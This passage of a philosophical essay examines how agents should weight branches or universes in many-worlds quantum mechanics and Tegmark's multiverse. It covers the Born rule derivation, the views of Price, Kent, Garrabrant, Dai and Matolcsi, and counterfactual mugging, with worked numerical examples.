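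Khawaja defends this rule as the best way to be accurate, where error is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth. If an agent with her eyes closed has credence q in heads, her total error across the three branches is 2 × (1 − q)² + q², which is smallest when q is 2/3. But adding the errors gives every branch the same importance. If we first multiply each error by its branch's weight, the best credence is 1/2, the total weight of the heads branches. An agent who doubts that branches should count equally will therefore also doubt this measure of accuracy.

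The main reply to all such rules is that there is no number of branches to count. Greaves argues that nothing determines exactly how finely to divide the quantum state into branches, and that slightly different divisions can produce wildly different numbers of branches while hardly changing the total weight of each result. Greaves also says that branching is generally continuous, since it often depends on quantities such as position. In his 2026 chapter, Wallace says that a more detailed description can have 10,000 branches where a coarser one has 100, and that there is no reason to expect even the ratios between the numbers of branches for different results to stay the same.

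Suppose a coarse description of the electron's measurement has one branch for each result, and a finer one has 300 branches for up and 100 for down. An agent who cares equally about every branch should be indifferent about signing on the coarse description, but on the finer one signing is worth 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5, even though the measurement and her successors are the same. If she cares about branches in proportion to their weight, signing is worth 0.6 on both descriptions.

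The same point counts against simply wanting as many successors as possible. In his 2005 paper, Wallace also argues that nobody could act on this wish, because they would have to keep track of countless microscopic events that never noticeably affect them. He compares it to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. A person with that wish could never do anything to fulfil it, so it is doubtful whether they really have it.

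Other alternatives to the Born rule fail in a similar way. For example, an agent might care about each branch in proportion to the square of its weight. If the up branch has a weight of 0.2 and the other branch 0.8, the squares are 0.04 and 0.64, so up gets about 6% of her concern. If a finer description divides the other branch into four branches of 0.2, all five squares are 0.04 and up gets 20%.

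This is a good objection to equal caring, but it doesn't show that anyone should care about weights. Wallace raises this worry himself by imagining a device that displays the weight of the branch it is in. An agent's successors would have no reason to care what it displayed, so it is odd that she should care on their behalf. He answers that quantum mechanics doesn't allow such a device. Any branch can be divided further, so the particular branch a successor is in has no weight. Only events, such as the electron's being up, have weights. This rules out the device, but the agent may still wonder why the weight of an event should affect how much its victims matter.

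Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, tries to reconcile counting with the Born rule. He agrees that the old way of counting fails, and proposes dividing the state into branches of equal amplitude before counting them. Suppose up has a total weight of 0.2 and down has 0.8. If each branch has a weight of 0.01, there are 20 branches with up and 80 with down. If each has a weight of 0.001, there are 200 and 800. Dividing the state more finely changes the numbers but not their ratio. Saunders models this on the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the microscopic states of a gas.

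*Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that Saunders's rule of counting branches of equal amplitude follows neither from his view of probability as frequency nor from the basic postulates of quantum mechanics. An Everettian can use the rule to count branches consistently. But choosing equal amplitudes guarantees agreement with the Born rule, and someone who cares equally about every successor will ask why branches must have equal amplitudes to be counted.

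### Accepting the rule without proof

Greaves concludes that measurement neutrality is true but cannot be the starting point of a proof. She thinks an Everettian should accept, more or less as a basic principle, that a rational agent cares about her successors in proportion to their branch weights. The Deutsch–Wallace argument still helps to show that this principle is coherent. The principle implies measurement neutrality, and measurement neutrality, together with the other axioms, implies the principle.

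Greaves compares caring about branches according to their weights to ordinary concern for one's own future. If a person is only a series of stages connected by causation and psychology, she can ask why she should care about the later stages. Greaves answers that caring about them is just what self-interest is. A person who did not care about her future could be consistent, but self-interest would be no less reasonable for the rest of us. Similarly, Greaves would think an agent who ignored branch weights was irrational, even if the agent was consistent.

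Greaves also suggests an evolutionary explanation. Just as creatures that neglected their future tended to leave no successors, those that neglected their high-weight successors tended to leave none in high-weight branches. This might explain why we care more about high-weight branches, but it cannot persuade someone who ignores weights, since she has no special interest in having successors in those branches.

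In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) raise this difficulty for attempts to derive the Born rule from rationality. Whatever rule of rationality is proposed, some agents will violate it and prosper in their branches, so Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should follow it. In a world with a single outcome, we could say that such agents were lucky and that their success was unlikely. Adlam and Barandes argue that an Everettian who says this is reasoning in a circle, because she needs the rule to call their success unlikely.

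This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to convince the agent without assuming that weights matter. It is less damaging to Greaves, who assumes that they do. She can say that the agent has little reason to care about those successes because they have little weight, and she does not claim that this would persuade someone who rejects the rule.

She also borrows the philosopher David Papineau's argument that critics hold Everettians to a double standard. Nobody has proved that people should be guided by chances in a world with a single outcome either. We accept that a 20% chance of olives should count for less than an 80% chance of chocolate, but it is hard to justify this without already assuming that chances matter. Baxter makes a similar comparison with collapse theories, which also have to postulate the Born rule.

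The two assumptions may be equally hard to prove, but they commit the agent to different things. Someone who takes a 20% chance of olives can hope that nobody will have to eat them, whereas the Everettian who signs the form knows that one of her successors will. The philosopher Huw Price thinks this difference matters.

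## Whether a branch that is certain to exist may be neglected

In *Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) imagines that a shark bites off his right leg. A clinic offers to replace it with a mirror-image copy of his left leg. He thinks it would be rational to accept, despite a small risk of losing the left leg too. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and give him the copy's only leg. He will have two good legs, and a man with none will wake up in another ward.

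Price doubts that a low branch weight justifies neglecting a branch. Someone who accepts an ordinary risk of losing both legs can more or less ignore the man with no legs, because he is confident that no such man will exist. In a branching world, even the ordinary operation leaves some successor without legs, and a low branch weight does not make him less real. Price says he would still be uncomfortable if he heard that the legless man in the other ward was in a branch of very low weight. Greaves would say that there is less of that successor, but Price cannot see why concern for someone should depend on how much of him exists.

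The example may be persuasive partly because the surgeons take a leg from one man to give it to another. An Everettian who signs the olive form takes nothing from either successor, though one of them still suffers because of a choice that benefits the other.

### Caring about the whole pattern

An agent with a caring measure first judges each branch only by what happens in it, and then takes a weighted average. Price objects to the first step because decision theory does not restrict what people may care about, and if all the branches are real, an agent may care about the whole collection. She may care how her worst-off successor fares, or how unequal her successors are, as a parent of several children might. Taking the weighted average is only one way of ranking whole collections of branches, so Price thinks the Deutsch–Wallace argument does not bear on someone who already ranks them differently.

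No caring measure fits an agent who ranks her options by how her worst-off successor fares. She is indifferent between giving both successors 0 and giving the spin-up successor 0 and the spin-down successor 10, since the worst-off gets 0 either way. A weighted average of the payoffs is the same for both options only if the spin-down branch has zero weight. She is also indifferent if the spin-up successor gets the 10 instead, so the spin-up branch must have zero weight too. But the weights must add up to 1. Zero weight on both branches would also make her indifferent between all options, and she prefers giving both successors 5 to giving both 0.

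Someone who cares about equality may even reject dominance. Price describes a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes no child worse off, but Price thinks many people would consider it worse because it is unjust.

He suggests that an agent might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum level for the sake of modest gains to others, but mind much less if good luck is spread unevenly among them. She might then play lotteries, since most of her successors would lose only the price of a ticket and one would be certain to win the jackpot. He does not offer a complete rule for living in a branching world.

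In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price earlier considered giving every outcome a weight of 1 because every outcome is certain. This makes sense if the weights are credences. But if they multiply utilities in a sum, dividing "down" into "down on an even reading" and "down on an odd reading" would count the chocolate twice. In his 2008 version, he gives up numerical weights and says only that every outcome has the same kind of claim to consideration. This avoids the double counting but leaves open how the agent should compare olives for one successor with chocolate for another.

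### Changing the utilities instead

Wallace (2009) replies in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* that an agent can express much of Price's concern by assigning bad outcomes a lower utility. If the olives have a utility of −10 instead of −1, signing is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 1 = −1.2, and she refuses. Wallace allows her to make this change when she thinks about the ethics of branching, though he is not inclined to make it himself.

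She would still sign if the olive branch had a weight of 0.01, because signing would then be worth 0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × 1 = 0.89. Someone who refuses at any weight above 0 violates Wallace's continuity axiom, under which a small enough change to the options never changes a preference. He defends the axiom by arguing that no physical agent can distinguish between acts with unlimited precision. But he also says that he uses it in his proof mainly to exclude infinite utilities, and that a version of the Born rule could allow for an agent who thought the olives infinitely bad.

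Changing the utilities is less helpful to someone who objects to inequality. The seventh child gets $1,000 under either will. To make his $1,000 worse under the second will, we would have to let its value depend on what his siblings get. In a branching world, the value of what happens in one branch would then depend on what happens in the others, which Price wanted to allow.

Price also reports Greaves's reply that a person about to branch, like a person facing an ordinary risk, is choosing for herself, whereas a parent writing a will is choosing for several other people. Principles of fairness between people may therefore not apply to one person's successors. Price answers that decision theory deals with whatever the agent cares about when she chooses, whether or not it will happen to her.

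Greaves is right that people accept pain for themselves that they would not impose on others. A dental patient, for example, puts up with the drill to have healthy teeth. But the same patient later benefits, whereas the successor who eats the olives never gets any chocolate. In that respect, the two successors are more like two people than like one person at different times.

### Losing half of everything

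Suppose an agent has to choose between two catastrophes. The first has a 1/2 probability of destroying every branch and otherwise does no harm. The second is certain to destroy branches with half the total weight. The probability in the first case has to come from ordinary ignorance, such as not knowing whether the billionth digit of pi is even. If a quantum measurement determined whether the first catastrophe happened, it would also be certain to destroy branches with half the total weight, and the options would be the same.

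Let the survival of every branch be worth 1 and the survival of none be worth 0. The table compares three agents, who differ in how much they value the survival of only some of the branches.

| Value of surviving branches with total weight w | Even chance of losing everything | Certain loss of half |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √w | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | √0.5 ≈ 0.71 |
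| w² | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5² = 0.25 |

The agent in the top row cares in proportion to weight, so she is indifferent between the two options. The agent in the middle row cares most that something survives, like a librarian with two copies of an old manuscript who would rather lose one for certain than take an even chance of losing both. The agent in the bottom row cannot accept the certain destruction of so many people, and prefers an even chance that nobody dies. Her reason is close to Price's, because accepting the certain loss would mean choosing a disaster with real victims over one that may have none.

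The agents' attitudes would also show in how they preferred to settle a dangerous gamble. The second would choose a quantum measurement, the third would choose an unknown digit of pi, and the first would have no preference between the two.

Each preference can lead to conflict after the world branches, although neither is circular. Suppose the world splits into two branches of equal weight, one of which is safe. People in the other branch can take a gamble with a 60% chance of saving all of it, or follow a plan that is certain to save half its weight. Before the split, the agent who values survival at √w values the gamble at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × √0.5 ≈ 0.88 and the plan at √0.75 ≈ 0.87, so she wants her successor in that branch to gamble. But if the successor treats her own branch as the whole world, she values the gamble at 0.6 and the plan at √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so she follows the plan.

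An agent who cares about each branch in proportion to its weight avoids this conflict. She values the gamble at 0.8 and the plan at 0.75 beforehand, and her successor values them at 0.6 and 0.5.

One of Wallace's axioms, diachronic consistency, forbids such conflicts between an agent and her successors. He argues that branching happens all the time, so an agent constantly at odds with her successors could not carry out any plan. The successor could avoid the conflict by continuing to take the safe branch into account, but this would violate another axiom, state supervenience, under which an agent's preferences depend only on the state her acts produce in her own branch. Price's agent has no reason to accept that axiom once the world has branched, because she still cares about the other branches. She can be consistent only if her successors base their decisions partly on worlds they can never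 observe.

### Other ways to care

The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately silly alternative to the Born rule. In Wallace's account of it, an agent should multiply each branch's weight by her body mass in that branch, because there is more of her where she is heavier. If two branches have equal weight and her mass is 60 kilograms in the first and 90 in the second, she should give 40% of her concern to the first and 60% to the second. Albert wanted to know what makes this rule irrational.

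Wallace answers that the rule violates diachronic consistency. The agent does not care about dieting for its own sake, but she wants her successors in good branches to gain weight and those in bad branches to lose it. The successors have no such wish, so she would have to hire minders to control what they ate. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that the conflict would disappear if fatter people had a greater amount of consciousness, because the successors would then want the same changes for the same reason. The supposition is strange, but it shows that Wallace's answer depends on what the successors care about as well as on the rule.

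Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, also credits Albert with the more general criticism that having good reason to behave as though the world were a certain way does not show that it is that way. Someone could therefore accept that betting by branch weight is rational and still deny that branch weights are probabilities.

Kent, a physicist, doubts that even betting that way is uniquely rational. He lists several other strategies for an agent who knows the branch weights. The table shows four of them applied to a choice between three options, with illustrative utilities. The median is the utility at the midpoint of the total weight when the branches are ordered from worst to best.

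| Option | Branch of weight 0.1 | Branch of weight 0.6 | Branch of weight 0.3 | Weighted average | Worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky | −20 | 4 | 6 | 2.2 | −20 | 4 | 6 |
| Jackpot | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

An agent who uses the weighted average chooses the steady option, as does one who considers only her worst-off successor. One who uses the median chooses the risky option. One who wants the best possible version of herself to exist somewhere, and cares little about the others, chooses the jackpot. Kent sees no reason to call this last agent's strategy irrational, because he thinks it is well defined and has a coherent motivation. He compares the problem to that of parents, who may divide an estate equally or according to need without supposing that logic requires either.

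Some of these strategies can give conflicting answers when a choice is repeated. Kent discusses an offer of money for standing in a radiation field. Suppose each minute there kills the agent in branches with 2% of the weight. If she uses the median and considers one minute at a time, she accepts each minute, because her median successor survives it. If she considers the whole hour at once, she refuses, because she would survive in branches with only about 30% of the weight.

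Kent concedes that this gives some support to diachronic consistency, but he doesn't think rationality always requires it. People's values change, partly because of their own decisions. He also says he could consistently want some of his successors to be kings and others beggars, knowing that a beggar would try to become a king. Wallace accepts that it is not irrational to make a copy of oneself for a disagreeable task and stop the copy from shirking, but he thinks this is possible only as an exception. Kent replies that it is just as rational when the task is to ensure that his successors lead different lives, even though they will never interact.

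Greaves defended branch weights partly by arguing that there was no workable alternative. Kent answers with an imaginary set of simulated worlds. Pressing a button replaces a world with several successors, and the beings who run the simulation write a number in each one. The successors' numbers always add up to the number of the world they replaced. The inhabitants would like to care equally about every successor, but they don't know how many there will be. They can consistently use the numbers as weights, and may have no other workable rule, but Kent argues that they still have no reason to think the numbers matter.

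Branch weights are part of the physics, whereas the simulators' numbers are only labels. But that alone doesn't make the weights a measure of how much anyone should care about each branch.

Kent also points out that weighting by the Born rule does not allow an agent to ignore every branch of low weight. A branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰ lowers the average utility by 100,000. In practice, she would have to leave out branches below some threshold without knowing whether one of them would have changed her decision.

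### Branches in which the agent is dead

In a lecture published in 2004, David Lewis argued that someone about to branch should disregard the branches in which she is dead, whatever their weight, because she will have no experiences in them to expect. He supposed that she should divide her expectations among the remaining branches according to their weights. On this view, Schrödinger's cat should expect to survive even if the branches in which it lives have very little weight. Lewis thought this a terrible prospect, because narrow escapes often leave the survivor injured, and the injuries would accumulate.

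Even if Lewis is right about what to expect, such branches may still matter to a decision. Suppose a sailor is deciding whether to take a life jacket. Her boat will capsize in branches with a total weight of 0.1. A good day's sailing is worth 10 to her, surviving a capsize after hours in cold water is worth 4, and drowning is worth 0. For simplicity, suppose she always drowns if she capsizes without a jacket.

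| | Every branch counts | Only branches with a survivor count |
|---|---|---|
| Take the jacket | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Leave it behind | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 10 |

If she discards the branches in which she drowns, she leaves the jacket behind, because taking it would lower the average by adding cold and frightened survivors. A successor whose boat had capsized would want the jacket, so the rule also violates diachronic consistency.

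Someone who believes in a single world also does not expect to experience being dead, but she still takes the life jacket because she would lose the rest of her life if she drowned. A successor who drowns loses just as much. The philosopher David Papineau replied to Lewis that believing in many worlds is no reason to get into the box with Schrödinger's cat. The many-worlds interpretation may also be false, in which case a sailor who drowns has no successors in other branches.

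Wallace's proof implies that an agent may ignore an outcome only if its weight is zero, which on the usual view means that no branch contains it. If she could ignore one outcome with a weight of 0.01, she could ignore any outcome of that weight, including each of a hundred that together made up her whole future. She would then have no preferences. But the proof assumes that any reward is available in any branch, and a dead agent cannot receive a reward. The proof therefore does not directly refute someone who ignores only the branches in which she is dead, though the case of the life jacket still counts against her.

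The sailor might say that she doesn't care about anything that happens after her death. She would then be indifferent between any two acts that differed only in what happened after she drowned. But she could still care how much weight the branches where she drowned had, just as the wristband robot could care how many guests went unchecked without caring what it did with those guests.

Most people care about what happens after their death. Price points out that decision theory applies as well to someone on her deathbed, who can prefer some futures to others without expecting to see any of them. If the sailor has children, they lose their mother in every branch where she drowns, and they are as real there as in the branches where she comes home.

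## Weights of caring over whole possible universes

The branches in which the sailor drowns obey the same physics as those in which she comes home, and quantum mechanics gives weights to the events in them. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed a much larger collection, in which every mathematical structure exists as its own universe. Many of these universes have different laws from ours, and some contain people with exactly our memories. No physical theory assigns weights across the whole collection.

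Someone who accepts Tegmark's proposal still has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. It will keep her dry in infinitely many universes and be a nuisance in infinitely many others, so she can't decide by counting them. She has to weight the universes, but it is unclear what the weights would measure.

### What the weights could mean

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai treated probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and compared four accounts of what the weights mean.

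| Which worlds are real | What a probability measures | Dai's difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief about which world is real | It seems arbitrary which one is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. We know nothing about the process that made one world real, so we have no basis for the starting probabilities. |
| All of them | Belief about which world I am in | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour one world over another, but the weights cannot all be equal. |
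| Some more than others | How real a world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and again we know nothing about the process responsible. |
| All of them | How much I care about a world | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about more. |

The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many worlds. Equal weights above 0 would add up to infinity, and weights of 0 would add up to 0.

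Dai thought the starting weights should represent complete ignorance, since they describe an agent who has not observed anything. But any particular set of weights seems to contain some information. Under one popular proposal, each world's weight is the chance that a computer that can run any program would produce that world's history if fed random 0s and 1s. Worlds with short programs then get most of the weight. However, which programs are short depends on the programming language, and Dai asked where the information about the language came from.

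The choice of programming language can matter a great deal. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi points out that in some contrived language, a very short program describes our laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. He also repeats Dai's question about trustworthy aliens who claim to have a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this, so someone who gives weight only to worlds that a computer could produce must give no weight to the possibility that the aliens are telling the truth.

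Dai leaned toward treating the weights as degrees of caring, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admitted that this might only add another hard problem to those we already have about values, and that it may never be solved.

### Caring more about simple universes

In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed a version of this idea. He doubted that it means anything to say that a whole universe exists, or that one exists more than another. When we say that Paris exists and Tolkien's city of Minas Tirith does not, Garrabrant takes this to mean only that Paris is in the universe we can see and Minas Tirith is not.

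Garrabrant illustrated his preferences with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a short rule. Suppose a starting pattern would eventually produce a civilisation, and one of its members would build a device to destroy their world. Garrabrant hopes the others would stop that member, even if no computer ever runs the pattern. His hope would be weaker if the rule took millions of binary digits to write down, because he thinks a rich world is more beautiful and important when it comes from a simple beginning.

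This preference can lead an agent to act as ordinary expectations would. Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to sow. In one universe the sun will rise tomorrow as usual. Another has the same laws plus a clause that puts the sun out tonight, and this clause adds 20 digits to the universe's description. A farmer with the same memories lives in each. If every extra digit halves a universe's weight, the dark universe has about a millionth of the weight of the other, so the farmer sows unless sowing would lose her about a million times as much in the dark universe as it would gain her in the other.

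Garrabrant's farmer sows even though she is certain that the sun will go out for someone exactly like her. A farmer who believed in only one universe, and thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the sun would go out, would also sow.

This seems unfair to people in complicated universes. Garrabrant answers that he is comparing two infinite collections, not one person with another, and that such collections have no fixed ratio. For example, we can sort the whole numbers into groups of one even number and a million odd ones, or into groups of one odd number and a million even ones, without leaving any out.

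He also argues that his weights are equal in another sense. He treats infinitely long tapes of 0s and 1s as descriptions of universes and counts every tape equally. If ten digits are enough to describe a universe, the rest of the tape can be anything, so one tape in 1,024 describes it. A universe that needs thirty digits is on about one tape in a billion.

A critic replied that he would still feel obliged to help people in a complicated universe if he could. He was also unimpressed that Garrabrant's view led to ordinary behaviour, since any strange set of beliefs can do that when combined with suitable values. This is a good reply to anyone who offers the farmer's good sense as evidence for the view, because Garrabrant chose weights that would make her sow.

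### The woman who cares only about universes with a god

Other weights lead to less ordinary behaviour. Garrabrant accepted that if someone cares only about universes that contain a god, and her idea of a god is not contradictory, she should act as if a god exists. He thought she would not be objectively wrong in any sense.

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to fast on Fridays. Fasting is worth 10 in universes with a god who asks for it and −1 in the others, where she just goes hungry. If she gave a thousandth of the weight to universes with such a god, fasting would be worth 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × (−1) = −0.989, and she should eat. But she gives all the weight to those universes, so fasting is worth 10 to her.

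Ruth need not have any false beliefs. She can agree that godless universes exist, that their laws are simpler, and that women with exactly her memories go hungry in them for nothing. She is also not mistaken about whether her own universe contains a god, because on this view she is in every universe that fits her experience, some with a god and some without.

She acts as if the godless universes did not exist, much as the wristband robot acted as if there were no unchecked guests. She can do this consistently because she gives weight to the universes that do contain a god. If her idea of a god were contradictory, no universe would contain one, and she would have no reason to prefer one act to another.

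One reader asked Garrabrant why he didn't walk into a casino and care really hard about winning. Another replied that this confused caring about winning with caring about what happens if one wins, the same distinction as in the 90% coin case. A gambler like Ruth cares about what happens only in universes where she wins.

Suppose this gambler can bet $1,000 on a single number at roulette, with a weight of 1/37 on winning $35,000. By those weights, the bet loses about $27 on average. She places it anyway and starts choosing a boat to buy with the winnings. She knows that she will both win and lose, and she doesn't expect her wishes to affect the wheel. But she thinks that if she loses, nothing she can still affect will matter.

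A version of her who has lost has no reason to look before crossing the road on her way home. Another reader asked what the versions who lost would want. If their values haven't changed, they want nothing they can get, and if they have, they will probably wish she had kept the money. Garrabrant stays out of the casino because he cares about the universes in which he would lose, and he doesn't want to stop caring about them.

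In the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a reader similarly asked why he shouldn't choose weights under which everything turns out as he wishes. The reply was that he probably doesn't care only about worlds where that happens. If someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real, he would be unlikely to put all his money into lottery tickets, which suggests that he already cares more about simple worlds. That may well be true of him, but it gives someone who would buy the tickets no reason to change.

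### Disagreement and mathematics

If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, Matolcsi wants to be able to say more than that their tastes differ, as he might about ice cream. It is hard to see what else he could say on Garrabrant's view, because he and his friend can agree about which universes exist and disagree only about how much each one matters. Opening the door may not settle the disagreement, since if the room is empty, the friend can say he cared just as much about the universes where Bigfoot is there.

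One of Dai's readers objected that a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste. The reply was that the starting weights would have to come from moral philosophy, but reasoning would still determine what followed from them. Two poker players with the same starting weights can therefore have a factual dispute about the odds, because one may have miscounted the cards. If their starting weights differ, their dispute may be only about values.

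Uncertainty about mathematics causes a different problem. Suppose someone who has never calculated the 10,000th digit of pi thinks it as likely to be 3 as 7. She can't be dividing her concern between universes where it is 3 and universes where it is 7, because the digit is the same in every universe. Garrabrant accepted this. He kept ordinary probabilities for mathematical uncertainty and treated weights as caring only when they concerned which universe one is in. He left open the possibility that he would one day believe in logically impossible universes too, and would then treat the digits of pi the same way.

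On Garrabrant's view, an agent who bets at the same odds on a digit of pi and on a coin toss has a different reason for each bet. She is certain that the coin lands heads in some universes and tails in others, and she cares about both kinds. The digit has only one value, and she doesn't know what it is. The view therefore replaces only some credences with caring, and Garrabrant still needs an account of the others.

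### Universes that are more or less real

The view that some universes are more real than others keeps the simplicity weights but treats them as facts about the universes. *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats each of us as a random draw from all possible conscious beings. No draw can give every member of an infinite set the same chance, so the essay supposes that the draw favours simplicity and that simpler universes "exist more."

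If infinitely many computers each ran a random string of digits as a program, simple universes would appear on more of them than complicated ones.

This would explain why our universe seems to have simple laws, since most of the reality that observers have would be in simple universes. Garrabrant thinks there is nothing to explain, because calling our situation unlikely requires a measure of how likely each universe is, and he doesn't believe there is one. His answer is consistent, but people who find the simplicity of physics striking may feel that he has ruled out the question without answering it.

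Degrees of reality would also mean that Ruth could be wrong to say she was probably in a universe with a god, since she could be mistaken about how much of her reality lay in such universes. She could still care only about those universes. Price's doubt about the man with no legs applies to whole universes too.

If someone cares in proportion to reality, the two views may recommend the same choices. In a discussion of *I like simplicity but not that much* (2014), a defender of caring weights said he would care in much the same way if the weights were degrees of reality. But he thought he might care less about complicated universes if only one universe existed and the weights were each universe's chance of being that one. He attributed this to risk aversion, like that of the librarian with two copies of a manuscript.

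### Paying for an outcome that did not happen

Ruth gives no weight to universes that she is certain exist. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov describes the opposite case, an agent who gives weight to an outcome that she is certain did not happen to her.

Omega, a completely honest being that can predict an agent's choices, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had not heard of the game before the toss, so she could not commit in advance, and she will never meet Omega again.

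| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| She would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, it was better to be someone who would pay. But she now knows the coin landed tails, and if tails has all the weight, paying just loses her $100.

Under Dai's updateless decision theory, she should pay. An agent uses her starting weights to find the best plan for every situation she might face, then carries out the part that applies to her, without changing the weights when she learns something. Keeping the weights fixed, which sounds like ignoring evidence, makes more sense if they express caring. When she learns that the coin landed tails, she learns which universes her payment comes from. This gives her no reason to care less about a woman like her in a universe where it landed heads, who gets $10,000 because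 both of them are disposed to pay.

Dai regards updating on evidence as an approximation that works in most situations. For example, once the first walker sees that it is raining, nothing she does with the umbrella affects the universes where it is dry. Those universes add the same amount to each of her options, as the football match did, so she takes the umbrella whether rain has a weight of 0.6 or 1. Omega's prediction is unusual because it connects what an agent does on tails to what the agent would get on heads.

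Nesov adds that the coin lands the same way in almost all quantum branches, so she can't be paying to benefit a successor in another branch of equal weight. Tegmark's larger collection of universes would still contain some in which the coin landed heads, but if there is only one world, nobody benefits from her $100.

Some of Nesov's readers thought she should pay even so. One imagined the coin landing heads and Omega telling her, "I'm sorry," because it had predicted she would refuse. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Another reader compared her to someone who is out when his neighbour Bob buys him a $100 lottery ticket. Bob chooses between the last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000, and picks the losing one. Most people would probably repay Bob. But they might do it for the sake of the friendship, and Bob, unlike Omega, did not make the prize depend on their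 willingness to repay him.

A stronger argument uses a version of the game in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the player would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who gives weight to both results gains $9,900 every time, while someone who cares only about the actual result refuses and gets nothing. The argument's proponent could not think of a game in which the second person was certain to do better.

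His opponent replied that a person can consistently limit her concern to the possible versions of herself that, for all she knows, she might be. He asked why these values should not be allowed, and if rationality requires only consistency, it is hard to see why not. The person in the changed game may regret being poorer, but she still gains nothing in the original game by paying after the coin has landed tails.

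Another reader invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two, and the probability that it is No-mega is p. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once she meets Omega. An updateless agent has to keep using her original weights, so whether she pays depends on the choice that Dai found arbitrary.

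Omega could also use an uncalculated digit of pi instead of a coin. If she loses, she loses in every universe, so no version of her gets the $10,000. Planning to pay may still have looked worth $4,950 before she knew the digit. But caring about people in other universes can't be her reason for paying.

### Matolcsi's mixture of weights

Matolcsi argued that probabilities are the wrong tool for such questions, then developed an alternative in two further posts in 2026. He agrees with Garrabrant that no universe is more real than another, but doubts that simplicity should determine how much each one matters.

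One of his objections is that people could exploit any formal rule. Suppose a moment in history has more weight if a short description picks it out. "Beside the largest obelisk in the universe" is a short description, so a civilisation could make its citizens matter more by building the obelisk. It could also write out the program for a happy universe so many times that it became the most common text anywhere. That universe would then have a short description and gain weight too.

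In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi (2026) proposes mixing many ways of weighting universes and the moments within them. He calls this Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. One way might be to rank universes by how dramatic they are, giving a weight of 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next and so on. Another favours the best moments. A third favours the worst moments, because he would like to make them a little less bad.

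The agent gives each way of weighting a fixed share of his concern. Suppose he gives 2% to one that covers all of space and time, with later moments counting slightly less. An act that fills another thousandth of that weighted total with joy adds 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 to the value of his choice. If he learned that there were a hundred times as many stars as he had thought, the share would stay at 2%, so the size of a universe cannot overwhelm everything else he cares about.

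Matolcsi gives mathematical simplicity only about 0.1% of his concern. He suspects that people who start with simplicity are already impressed by the success of physics. He imagines God telling such a person from a burning bush that this is the most just and merciful world, full of spirits and miracles. It would be odd for that person to walk away because they had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds.

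He nonetheless acts mostly as though he lived in a simple universe, because he doubts that he can do much for the others. A very dramatic universe would probably have dragons that defied gravity, whereas everything around him falls the same way. He could influence the dramatic universe only if, for example, a god there had made this orderly one to raise heirs.

He gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, and cuts this to a quarter because they are so contrived. Multiplying by the other 99.9% of his concern leaves about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for simple universes. So about a fifth of his influence on what he cares about is outside simple universes. He reduces this to a tenth because he seems to live at an unusually important time if the world is as it looks, and then to a hundredth because he has little idea what would help in the other cases.

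Matolcsi admits that he more or less made these numbers up. Because of them, he puts a little more effort into becoming wise and good, which might be useful in almost any universe, and perhaps calls his grandparents slightly more often. He gives about 1 in 10,000 to an existing religion being true, and he is not converting to one.

Ruth could accept Matolcsi's estimates of what she can influence and still fast, because she cares only about universes with gods. Matolcsi also cares about simple universes, so he can turn to those instead. Ruth has no such alternative, however far-fetched the story connecting her fast to a god.

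## Whether weights of caring can answer to evidence

Suppose Ruth fasts for forty years and never sees any sign of a god. If her weights were credences, she would have to consider how likely this silence would be if a god existed, and she might begin to doubt. But her weights measure only how much each universe matters to her. The silence shows that she isn't in a universe whose god answers prayers promptly, but she can go on caring only about the many universes with quieter gods that remain possible.

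Evidence can show that a belief is probably false, but it is unclear how an observation could show that someone had cared about the wrong things. This is a serious difficulty for the many-worlds interpretation. Physicists accept quantum mechanics largely because the frequencies of results in repeated experiments match the Born rule. If branch weights measure only how much to care about each successor, it is hard to see why matching frequencies should be evidence for the theory.

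### Learning from a result

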